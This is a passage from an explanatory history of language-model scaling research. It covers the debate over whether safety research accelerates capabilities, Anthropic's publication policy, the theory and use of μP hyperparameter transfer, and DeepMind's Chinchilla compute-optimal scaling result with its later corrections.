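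*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the argument that others would have done the work anyway. It responds to Christiano, who had written that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue, that people would have developed it in any case, and that safety research adds only a small part of total progress. Conjecture argues that machine learning is not an efficient market. Few researchers work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an obvious idea could go unused for years. Conjecture also argues that small contributions would add up if every safety researcher excused them in this way, and that a small push early on could bring dangerous AI much closer because progress is roughly exponential at first.

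Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, objected to the last step in the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. Suppose capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself:

dC/dt = k × C

A discovery that raises C by a fraction g moves the whole curve earlier by a constant ln(1 + g) ÷ k. If C doubles every year, a 10% jump brings the dangerous threshold forward by 50 days, whether it was two years away or twenty. Shah concluded that one need only estimate how long everyone else would have taken to make the same progress. He also pointed out that the "slight" push in Conjecture's graph equalled between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe.

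Conjecture answered that its graph was only meant as a reminder that effects compound, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment. At 20% a year, that becomes about $12 billion after ten years. But money already in the field grows by the same factor, so the lead in time stays the same. Another commenter suggested that the claim might hold if growth is faster than exponential. If C grows at a rate proportional to C², for instance, a 10% jump in C removes about 9% of the time remaining, which is 11 months if ten years remain and about 2 months if two years remain. Early discoveries would then matter more than late ones, as Conjecture believed. The commenters did not settle which kind of growth describes AI.

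The scaling laws could have had this kind of effect if they attracted money that paid for the chips and research behind further advances. This is plausible, but it is also the part of their influence that is hardest to separate from GPT-3's.

### Using up potential early

The other main defence is that faster early progress reduces the overhang, the AI safety term for unused potential that remains for later. If companies had held back while chips became cheaper and more plentiful, someone might later have trained a much larger model in a single step, leaving society little time to adjust. Christiano has recalled that this was a fairly common argument, and a motive, at OpenAI in its early days.

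A commenter replying to Conjecture put numbers on it. Suppose research makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would. The arrival of dangerous AI might then move forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production, training of new researchers and product development all take time of their own. The world loses a year now and gets back half a year later. If a year close to the danger is worth twice as much as a year now, because safety researchers can study more realistic systems and more people are paying attention, the two effects cancel. In general, early progress comes out ahead when

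share of the time recovered × value of a later year relative to a year now > 1

The commenter thought that faster progress had probably gone from good to bad around GPT-3. Conjecture put the change at GPT-2 or a similar event, which it believed had committed the field to one large general model when safer approaches were possible. The scaling-law paper came out between the two models, in January 2020, so the two sides disagree about the period in which the researchers did their work.

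The weak part of the argument is the share of time recovered. A third commenter thought that closing an overhang is clearly good only if someone was almost certain to close it anyway and closing it doesn't lead to more spending or new ideas. Scaling did lead to more spending. Microsoft built more data centres for OpenAI and Nvidia made more chips, so using up the existing hardware also led companies to make more. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies technological progress, added preliminary evidence from AI and other technologies that large advances did not seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards, whereas the overhang argument predicts a slowdown. The dataset was small and the researcher had not done rigorous statistics.

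### An estimate of the cost

The debate under Conjecture's post also produced a rare attempt to calculate how much harm safety research does by advancing capabilities. The estimate, whose author was probably Christiano, multiplies three factors:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

Each month, safety researchers as a group produce a month of safety progress and bring capabilities forward by A × B months. A is their share of all AI researchers, and B is how much each of them adds to capabilities compared with someone working on capabilities directly. C is the number of months of safety research equivalent to one month of faster capabilities.

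| Factor | Meaning | Value in the estimate | For the scaling laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers | 1% to 10% | Much smaller: only a few people |
| B | Effect on capabilities, compared with working on them directly | 10% | Much larger: the whole field used the results |
| C | Harm of a month of faster capabilities, relative to the good of a month of faster safety research | 10 in 2023 | Lower around 2020 |

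With these values the harm is between 1% and 10% of the benefit. The commenter then reduced this to between 0.3% and 3%, or about 1% as a single figure. In this view, capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, and the rest comes from better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce. Avoiding the harm by dropping 30% of possible safety topics would set safety research back at least two to four times as much as doing 30% less work, because more people would crowd into the remaining topics.

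People disagree about B more than any other factor. The commenter believed that many in the safety community would put it near 100%, and would raise it to ten times the direct effect for good alignment work. At 100%, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit. At ten times, the harm is one to ten times the benefit.

The estimate covers all safety research, and the scaling laws are an extreme case. A direct guess at how many months the laws brought capabilities forward can replace A and B. C would be lower, since the commenter thought it had been much less than 10 in earlier years, when faster progress had little useful preparation to disrupt. But the discount for chips should go, because it treats growth in compute as independent of research, and the charge against the scaling laws is that they persuaded companies to buy more compute.

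The benefit is the hardest part to estimate. The estimate credits safety researchers with a full month of safety progress each month, but a formula for predicting loss makes no model safer by itself. Suppose the laws brought capabilities forward by three months and safety research by one. The harm is then 30 times the benefit if C is 10, and three times if C is 1. If they brought capabilities forward by only two weeks and C is 1, the benefit is twice the harm. Nobody has good evidence for any of these inputs, so neither the 1% figure nor this calculation can show whether the scaling laws did more harm than good.

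The commenter thought such side effects mattered far less than deliberate efforts to advance AI for the sake of safety, and Conjecture said these efforts were its main concern too. If Hao's account is right, GPT-3 was one of these efforts.

### Anthropic's publication policy

Anthropic began with the same dilemma. It argued in 2023 that safety research needs frontier models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Kaplan told the senators that outside access to such models was not enough, because a company must develop its own to study their internal workings and training. He and Anthropic acknowledged the danger that "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies" and called the trade-off a balancing act.

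Part of the company's answer was to keep some results private. It divided its research into work on capabilities, work on methods that make models more helpful and honest, and work on checking whether models really are safe. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish the first kind, which included research that makes language models more efficient, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. Kaplan's 2020 rule for dividing a compute budget seems to fall into that category, so his best-known result might have stayed private under the policy he helped to set. The policy did not restrict the third kind, which included mechanistic interpretability.

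Anthropic paired this with restraint over releases, but the restraint did not last. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to offer it to the public once the gap between Claude and its rivals had narrowed. A month after Anthropic described this history, TechCrunch reported on the company's pitch to investors, which included plans for a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Training it would take about 10²⁵ operations, some 30 times as many as GPT-3. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as a frontier model, and it has competed at the frontier since. Some early supporters had understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier forward. Several employees later said that this had been a strategic priority, never a commitment.

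It is much harder to tell from outside how far Anthropic has kept to the publishing part of the policy, because withheld results leave few traces. Even complete secrecy would block only one of the ways OpenAI's scaling work spread. Irving brought his memo with him to DeepMind, and a product that anyone could try prompted Google's leaders to act.

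## 2020 to 2026: hyperparameter transfer, from infinite-width theory to training runs

When Kaplan and colleagues fitted their scaling laws in 2020, they lowered the learning rate of larger models by a rule of thumb and suspected that the networks' width made this necessary. Ten months later, *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) presented a theory that accounted for the effect, although Yang and Hu had started from the more abstract question of what a neural network does as its width goes to infinity. Both worked at Microsoft and gave scientific reasons for their work. Unlike the OpenAI group, they did not present it as part of an effort to make AI safe.

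### What a network does at infinite width

Theorists like to study infinitely wide networks because sums of very many small contributions are more predictable than sums of a few. If a wide network behaves almost like an infinitely wide one, the equations for the infinite network describe it too. The best-known result of this kind, the neural tangent kernel of 2018, is that training an infinitely wide network can reduce to a simple linear procedure. In that case, each training example changes the prediction for any other input by an amount that depends on a fixed measure of their similarity, called the kernel.

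Yang and Hu thought this was a poor model of real networks. In the kernel limit, training does not change a network's features, the signals that its hidden layers compute from an input. Language models are useful because pre-training gives them good features, but Yang and Hu proved that in the kernel limit, pre-training gives a network no better a start on a new task than random weights do.

The standard set-up, meaning the default rules in common software, turned out to have a related problem. In a network with n units per layer, the hidden weights start with a variance of 1/n and every layer has the same learning rate. Take the plain optimizer, and make one update to the weights between two hidden layers with learning rate η. Then

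change in each signal of the later hidden layer ≈ η × √n

change in the network's output ≈ η × n

The output changes more because the update pushes each hidden signal in the direction set by its output weight, so the n changes add up instead of cancelling. With a fixed learning rate, the output of a wide enough network blows up after one step. To prevent this, the learning rate has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n. But then each hidden signal changes by only about 1/√n, which at a width of 10,000 is 1% of its size. The network still learns, because these small changes all push the output the same way, but its features hardly change, and at infinite width they don't change at all.

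Yang and Hu then considered a family of set-ups that differ in the power of n that scales each layer's weights, initial variance and learning rate. They proved that any stable set-up in the family that learns something either learns features at infinite width or behaves like a kernel, but not both. Exactly one set-up changes every layer as much as possible while staying stable. They called it the maximal update parameterization, or μP. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the result to Adam and similar optimizers.

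They could also compute the infinite-width μP network exactly for two small tasks. One was Word2Vec, an early method for turning words into vectors. The kernel network's vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while feature-learning networks separated the cities from the states, more cleanly as the networks got wider. The infinite network beat both the kernel and the finite networks.

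### Why the learning rate must shrink with width

Yang and Hu's first version covered only the plain optimizer. Language model developers mostly use Adam or AdamW, which adds weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). *Tensor Programs V* worked out the rules for Adam, and the main one can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

Take one unit in a hidden layer. It adds up n signals from the layer before, each of typical size 1:

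h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Under the default rules, the random initial weights in a network of width n have a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the weighted sum of n inputs at a typical size of 1 at any width.

Now train for one step. The gradient for weight wⱼ is δ × xⱼ, where δ is the rate at which the loss changes with h. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's own size, which removes the size and leaves roughly the sign. Every weight therefore moves by about the learning rate η, whatever the width:

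change in wⱼ ≈ −η × sign(δ) × sign(xⱼ)

Feed in the same input again. Each change in a weight multiplies its signal xⱼ, and sign(xⱼ) × xⱼ is just the absolute value |xⱼ|, which is never negative. So none of the n terms cancel:

change in h ≈ −η × sign(δ) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ −η × sign(δ) × n × average |x|

The change in the signal is proportional to η × n, so the learning rate η has to be proportional to 1/n to keep the change the same at every width. A different input overlaps only partly with the first one, so some terms cancel, but the sum still grows with n as long as the overlap stays at a fixed fraction.

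The table shows the size of the effect for signals with a typical size of 1 and an average absolute value of 0.8.

| Width | Change in signal, learning rate fixed at 0.001 | Learning rate scaled as 1/n | Change in signal, scaled rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 2,048 | 1.6 | 0.000125 | 0.2 |
| 8,192 | 6.6 | 0.00003 | 0.2 |

At a width of 8,192, the scaled rate moves each weight by only 0.3% of its initial size, compared with 1.6% at a width of 256. The signal changes by the same amount because more weights move together. (A later version of the theory states the rule in terms of the spectral norm, the most a matrix can stretch any input vector.)

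The other layers need different rules. A language model's input layer is the embedding, a table with a row of n numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each signal it produces is a single number from the table rather than a sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay constant. The output layer adds up n signals, so its learning rate falls as 1/n, like that of the hidden layers. Its weights must also start smaller than usual. Training moves the hidden signals in directions that match the output weights, so the n products of the two add up instead of cancelling. If the weights have a typical size of 1/√n, the output changes by about √n. Starting them at a size of 1/n, a variance of 1/n², keeps that change constant.

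| Layer | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, μP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input (embedding) and biases | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | constant | 1/n |

Transformers also need a change to attention, the operation that determines which tokens the model draws on. Attention scores a pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors of length d, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the products. Transformers usually divide this score by √d, which suits unrelated vectors. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so μP divides by d instead.

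The table also shows why adjusting a single learning rate can't fix the standard set-up. The rate has to fall with width for the hidden layers but stay constant for the embedding, so lowering it for all layers leaves a wide model that hardly learns its embeddings. In the tests for *Tensor Programs V*, the widest standard Transformers still performed worse than μP ones after the learning rate had been tuned for each.

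### Tuning a small model for a large one

In the recipe that *Tensor Programs V* calls μTransfer, developers set up the large model in μP, tune a narrower version of it, and copy its settings to the large model. The best learning rate for the simple image classifier had shifted tenfold under the standard rules, but in μP the rate that was best at a width of 128 was also best at 8,192.

The first realistic test used a German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters. The researchers could try 64 combinations of settings on a quarter-width version with the compute needed to try five at full size. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.3 when they searched on the small model and 35.0 when they searched on the large one, and the gap was wider at the 25th percentile (35.3 against 33.6). Copying the small model's settings to the large one without μP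 made training diverge.

They then tuned BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. They tried 256 combinations of six settings on a 13-million-parameter prototype and used the best combination for both BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and BERT-large, with 350 million. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 using Nvidia's well-tuned settings.

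The largest test was on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Here the small model had a width of 256 instead of 4,096 and about 40 million parameters. The team ran 467 trials, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens of text and 117 on 16 billion. Counting compute as parameters times tokens, the search cost

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 7%

of the compute for the final run. One short trial took about 1/12,500 of it.

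| Test | 6.7B, μP settings | 6.7B, re-run with original settings | 6.7B, as published in 2020 | 13B, as published in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

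The model did about as well as the published GPT-3 version twice its size. But the improvement can't be credited to μP alone, because the baseline re-run differed from the μP run in two other ways. It was supposed to use the same position encoding as the μP model, but the team discovered after finishing that it had used the older one. It also used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, while the μP run kept diverging in 16-bit until the team switched it to 32-bit. The team lacked the compute to repeat the baseline. The 7% figure is still sound, since it depends only on the sizes of the runs.

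The team also used transfer in reverse to find out why a large model was failing. When a Transformer of width 8,192 diverged midway through training, they applied its settings to a model of width 256, which failed in the same way and took little compute to examine. Its attention scores were blowing up, and the team later confirmed that this had also happened in the large model.

The method in *Tensor Programs V* is useful only if the best hyperparameters converge with width much faster than the loss does, and in 2022 nobody could explain why they would. The small model must be wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large one, yet still perform much worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a formal proof that learning rates transfer across width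 came only in 2026, and it covers only linear networks.

### Depth, batch size and training length

When developers make a model wider, they usually also add layers, use larger batches and train on more text. *Tensor Programs V* reported that settings usually transferred across these changes too, above some minimum size, but it gave a theoretical justification only for width. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer well.

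Depth was the first gap that theorists filled. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, so with L layers the effect of an update accumulates L times. Two later methods multiply each layer's contribution by L^−α and its learning rate by L^(α−1). The product of these factors is always 1/L, so the total change across L layers does not grow with depth. Depth-μP, which Yang and others published in 2024, uses α = ½. CompleteP, published in 2025, uses α = 1. Its researchers, from several universities and the chip company Cerebras, had found that transfer got worse with α = ½. One of them, Joel Hestness, had led the Baidu scaling study in 2017.

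That December, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple disagreed in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025). They found that learning rates transferred across depth with either value, and that α = ½ gave a slightly better loss on their largest model. They also corrected a mistake in CompleteP's rule for a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero.

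Their rule for batch size has a simple justification when the gradient is mostly noise. If the batch grows by a factor of κ, the same text gives κ times fewer updates, and the noise in each gradient falls by a factor of √κ. Adam rescales the noise to a fixed size, so the accumulated effect of the noise depends on the number of updates times η², where η is the learning rate. Raising η by a factor of √κ keeps this product constant. It also preserves the useful part of the movement, because the drop in updates is offset by the larger learning rate and by Adam dividing the useful part of the gradient by noise that is √κ times smaller. Weight decay also rises by a factor of √κ.

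Under the rule for training length, the learning rate falls with the inverse square root of the number of tokens if the batch size stays the same, so a run on four times as much text needs half the learning rate. The 2022 test on GPT-3 carried settings from runs of 4 and 16 billion tokens to one of 300 billion without this correction. If the newer rule applies there, the learning rate was about four times too high, and the model might have done even better with a lower one.

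Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested whether different parts of a network should have their own settings. They divided a 50-million-parameter model into 13 types of component and searched for the best learning rate, initial scale and other optimizer settings for each. At that size, a model with the best shared settings had to train 2.3 times as long to perform equally well. When they copied the separate settings to a run that used about 600 times as much compute, the speed-up fell to 1.32 times. The search was difficult because good settings often lay close to ones that made training diverge.

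### New kinds of attention

The original theory assumed a simpler Transformer than most developers now train. Many models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, use grouped-query attention, in which several sets of queries share one set of keys and values to save memory. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the usual μP rules fail for these models, with the best learning rate shifting as more sets of queries share each set of keys and values. Their correction multiplies the usual learning rate for the key and value weights alone by (1 + √r)/2, where r is the number of sets of queries sharing each set of keys and values. For r = 4, this raises the rate by 50%. Even with the correction, they found that transfer between models with different amounts of sharing was noisy, and they advise caution.

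The failure was hard to spot because the faulty version passed the standard test for a μP implementation, in which developers train models of several widths for a few steps and confirm that the internal signals stay the same size. Chickering and colleagues explain that correct changes in earlier layers can mask errors in one set of weights, and they recommend measuring the weights directly.

The opposite happened in hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space layers. State-space layers read text one token at a time, keep a compact running summary, and need less computation than attention. They fall outside the theory's assumptions, and every version that Seo and colleagues tried failed the standard test, but the original μP rules still kept the same best learning rate across widths from 256 to 2,048. Other researchers' rules, derived specifically for state-space layers, did worse,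 with a final loss 5% to 8% higher. Seo and colleagues credit AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update, evening out differences between the two kinds of layer. Most of their sweeps used only seven learning rates, each about three times the last, so they would have missed small shifts in the best rate.

Together these two cases weaken the standard test considerably. A developer can't rely on it to show whether settings will transfer, and has to train models at several sizes to find out.

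### How much of the theory is needed

The derivation of μP makes assumptions that don't hold in real training. It keeps the number of training steps and the amount of data fixed as width goes to infinity, but developers train larger models for many more steps on more data. It also assumes that updates stay well aligned with the signals they act on, but the measured alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete.

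Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked why μP works. Under AdamW, it differs from their version of the standard set-up in four settings: the learning rate of the embedding, the learning rate of the normalization layers (which keep signals at a steady size), the initial output weights, and the attention scaling. They trained Transformers with all 16 combinations of these settings, at widths from 128 to 2,048. For each combination, they measured how well a formula predicted the loss at every width and learning rate, and whether errors in the learning rate mattered more or less as models grew. They also estimated the loss at very large width.

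The standard set-up did nearly as well as μP on the last two measures, but its training was unstable near the best learning rate, which made the loss about three times as hard to predict. Speeding up its embedding layer removed almost all of the difference from μP, and slowing down μP's embedding layer made μP unstable too. Changing only the attention scaling, in either direction, made transfer more fragile. Slowing the embedding layer partway through a μP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, with larger increases for earlier slowdowns.

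This supports the part of the 2022 diagnosis that identified slow embeddings as a defect of the standard set-up, but it suggests that most of the other changes are unnecessary with AdamW. The experiment tests only what μP adds to the 1/n rule for hidden layers, not the rule itself, because Kalra and Barkeshli's standard set-up also divides every learning rate by n. Their largest models had about a billion parameters, and they trained each configuration once, on one dataset.

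A more direct challenge came from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared μTransfer with the alternative of measuring the best learning rate on small models and fitting a formula. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. From models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters they found

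best learning rate ∝ parameters^−0.22 × tokens^−0.35

so doubling the model lowers the rate by 14% and doubling the text lowers it by 22%. They then trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with μTransfer. The fitted rate did better at both sizes. After a final stage of training, the 4-billion model scored 43.5% against 42.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 42.8% against 40.6% on a similar exam in Chinese.

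Zhou and colleagues suggest that better network designs have removed the problem that μP was invented to solve. Their models use QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. In the standard set-up, internal signals blew up as width increased without QK-norm, but not with it. Separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers gave no noticeable gain.

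That last result seems to conflict with the Apple team's 1.32-fold speed-up, because the Apple models also used QK-norm. But Apple jointly tuned far more settings, for more types of component, while the Shanghai group tuned only learning rates, one part of the network at a time. The Shanghai comparison also doesn't test μP alone, because its μTransfer runs used a set of borrowed rules, including one for going from 200 to 500 billion tokens, and a fault in any of them could explain the gap. Still, it is good evidence that a developer with the compute for the small runs may do better to fit a formula, at least for this kind of model.

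### Who uses it

Published work shows that developers have adopted μP, but unevenly. Chickering and colleagues report that developers have used it to train models of at least 13 billion parameters with settings copied directly from small ones. They cite several groups, including two that combined μP with low-precision arithmetic. Cerebras included experiments with μP when it published the recipe for its Cerebras-GPT models in 2023, and its researchers later worked on CompleteP and grouped-query attention. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) tested μP on models of up to 10 billion parameters.

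Other developers have published different recipes. DeepSeek fitted formulas for the learning rate and batch size of its first language models. Seo and colleagues note that developers of production hybrid models generally retune at each size. The developers of Falcon-H1, a family of hybrids of up to 34 billion parameters, jointly tuned 35 multipliers, mainly to keep training stable and improve performance. Since developers had these alternatives, μP probably helped mainly by reducing the compute needed to find good settings, especially for groups without enough compute to fit their own formulas.

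The practices of closed laboratories are mostly a matter of rumour. People often suggest that OpenAI used μP for GPT-4, because the model's 2023 technical report lists *Tensor Programs V* in its bibliography. The listing shows only that OpenAI knew the paper, which was already clear because five of its ten authors worked there. The paper's 6.7-billion-parameter test used OpenAI's own GPT-3 code, so OpenAI had tried the method on a fairly large model before it presented GPT-4. But the GPT-4 report omits the training method, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI copied settings from small models with μP, fitted formulas to those settings, or did something else.

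The evidence from xAI, which Yang and one of the five OpenAI authors helped found in 2023, is also inconclusive. xAI's released code for its Grok-1 model multiplies the embeddings and the outputs by fixed constants, as many μP implementations do. But at any single width, choosing such constants can make μP and the standard set-up identical. They differ in how the settings change with model size, which can't be seen from one model released at one size.

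## 2022: compute-optimal training and the Chinchilla result

Hyperparameter transfer helps a developer find settings for a large model, but the developer must still decide how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any additional compute to train a larger model. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind instead recommended doubling the training tokens whenever the parameters double. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about five times larger and the training text less than twice as long, while the new rule makes both about 3.2 times larger.

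### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to estimate, in three ways, the best split of a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens.

In the training-curve method, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of run, then found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the fixed-budget method, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving each model as many tokens as its budget allowed. Models that were too small or too large did worse, so they fitted a parabola to the loss plotted against size and found its minimum. In the formula method, they fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs.

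| Method | Best model size grows as compute to the power | Best amount of text grows as compute to the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan's 2020 rule | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The fixed-budget method gave a model-size exponent of 0.50 on a second collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared their rule directly with Kaplan's by training two models, each with a budget of 10²¹ operations. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size Kaplan's rule recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the size their own rule recommends. The models had the same proportions, batch size and peak learning rate, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

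### The formula and the condition for the best split

The equation has the same shape as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no model can beat. A ÷ N^α is a size penalty, the extra loss that even a perfectly trained network has because it is limited to N parameters. B ÷ D^β is a text penalty, the extra loss from stopping training after D tokens. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

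Compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model means less text. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% fewer tokens. The size penalty shrinks by α% of itself and the text penalty grows by β% of itself. If the saving is larger than the cost, the model should grow further, and if it is smaller, the model is already too large. At the best split the two are equal:

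α × (A ÷ N^α) = β × (B ÷ D^β)

Replacing D with C ÷ 6N, where C is the budget, and solving for N gives

N = (αA ÷ βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C ÷ 6)^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, model size and the amount of training text both grow as the square root of the compute budget, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that this ratio is constant only if the exponents are equal, so any single figure for it is an approximation. The training-curve method gave 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for models from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the fixed-budget method gave 20 to 27. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates.

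DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its budget was

6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs. Setting this equal to Gopher's training compute gives N ≈ 65 billion parameters and D ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens. By this rule, Gopher was more than four times too large and was trained on less than a quarter of the text it should have been.

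### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D approximation, this took 17% more compute than Gopher, but Hoffmann and colleagues counted operations in more detail and treated the two runs as using equal compute.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, exam questions | 60.0% | 67.6% |
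| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, facts from memory (64 examples given) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios). It also beat the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on most of the tests run on both models. Because Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it needs far less memory and compute to run.

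Some of this lead came from changes other than the new split. DeepMind had also replaced Adam with AdamW, kept a more precise copy of the weights during training, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of text. At 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and higher precision clearly beat Gopher's set-up with the split unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues don't estimate how much these changes contributed at full size. They also warn that because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, its training data was more likely to include passages from the test sets, so they put more weight on exams such as MMLU than on measures of text prediction. They had only two comparable runs at this scale, with none in between. The comparison at 10²¹ operations is cleaner evidence for the split itself, though it used much smaller models.

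### An error in the published formula

The formula method had pointed to a model of about 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, well below the estimates from the other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again.

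They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, this rounding changes the text penalty by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

The table applies the condition for the best split to Gopher's budget, using each set of values.

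| Values | α | β | Best model size | Best amount of text | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As printed in 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30 billion | 2.8 trillion | 91 |
| The same fit before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 38 billion | 2.2 trillion | 58 |
| Corrected fit of 2024 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 67 billion | 1.2 trillion | 18 |

The corrected fit also has E = 1.817, A = 482 and B = 2,085. Besiroglu and colleagues put the ratio from the original fit at about 70, and it rises slowly with the budget. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods and with Chinchilla. The error did not affect Chinchilla because DeepMind had chosen a size at the top of its 40-to-70-billion-parameter range.

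The corrected values also show that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Its size penalty was about 0.05 and its text penalty about 0.13. At the best split for the same compute, each would have been about 0.08, and the total would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.16. With the best split, a developer could have reached Gopher's loss using about half the compute. Smaller errors waste much less compute, because loss changes little near the best split. A model twice or half the best size needs only about 19% more compute to reach the same loss.

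This tolerance is useful because the best ratio is still uncertain. The original paper reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. With realistic error bars, their fit allows 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more. For a fixed budget, the ratio is inversely proportional to the square of the model's size, so this tenfold range corresponds to models within about a factor of two of the size that gives 20 tokens per parameter.

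### Why the 2020 rule was different

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group had used one schedule, long enough for about 130 billion tokens, for every run. Shorter runs therefore stopped while the learning rate was still high, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Two studies in 2024 tested this explanation, and both found that it accounted for little of the gap.

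Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference between the two results to Kaplan's group leaving the embedding out of its parameter counts. The embedding is a tiny share of a large model's parameters, but it can be half of them in a model of about 20 million. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embedding from the count, and simulated models in Kaplan's range of sizes, from under a thousand to 1.6 billion parameters. The model-size exponent was 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and measured an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embedding.

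In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used over 900 training runs to reproduce Kaplan's result and then corrected it one step at a time. They compared their results with an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's group had measured before adjusting for the effect of large batches.

| Set-up | Exponent on text like Kaplan's | Exponent on general web text |
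| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
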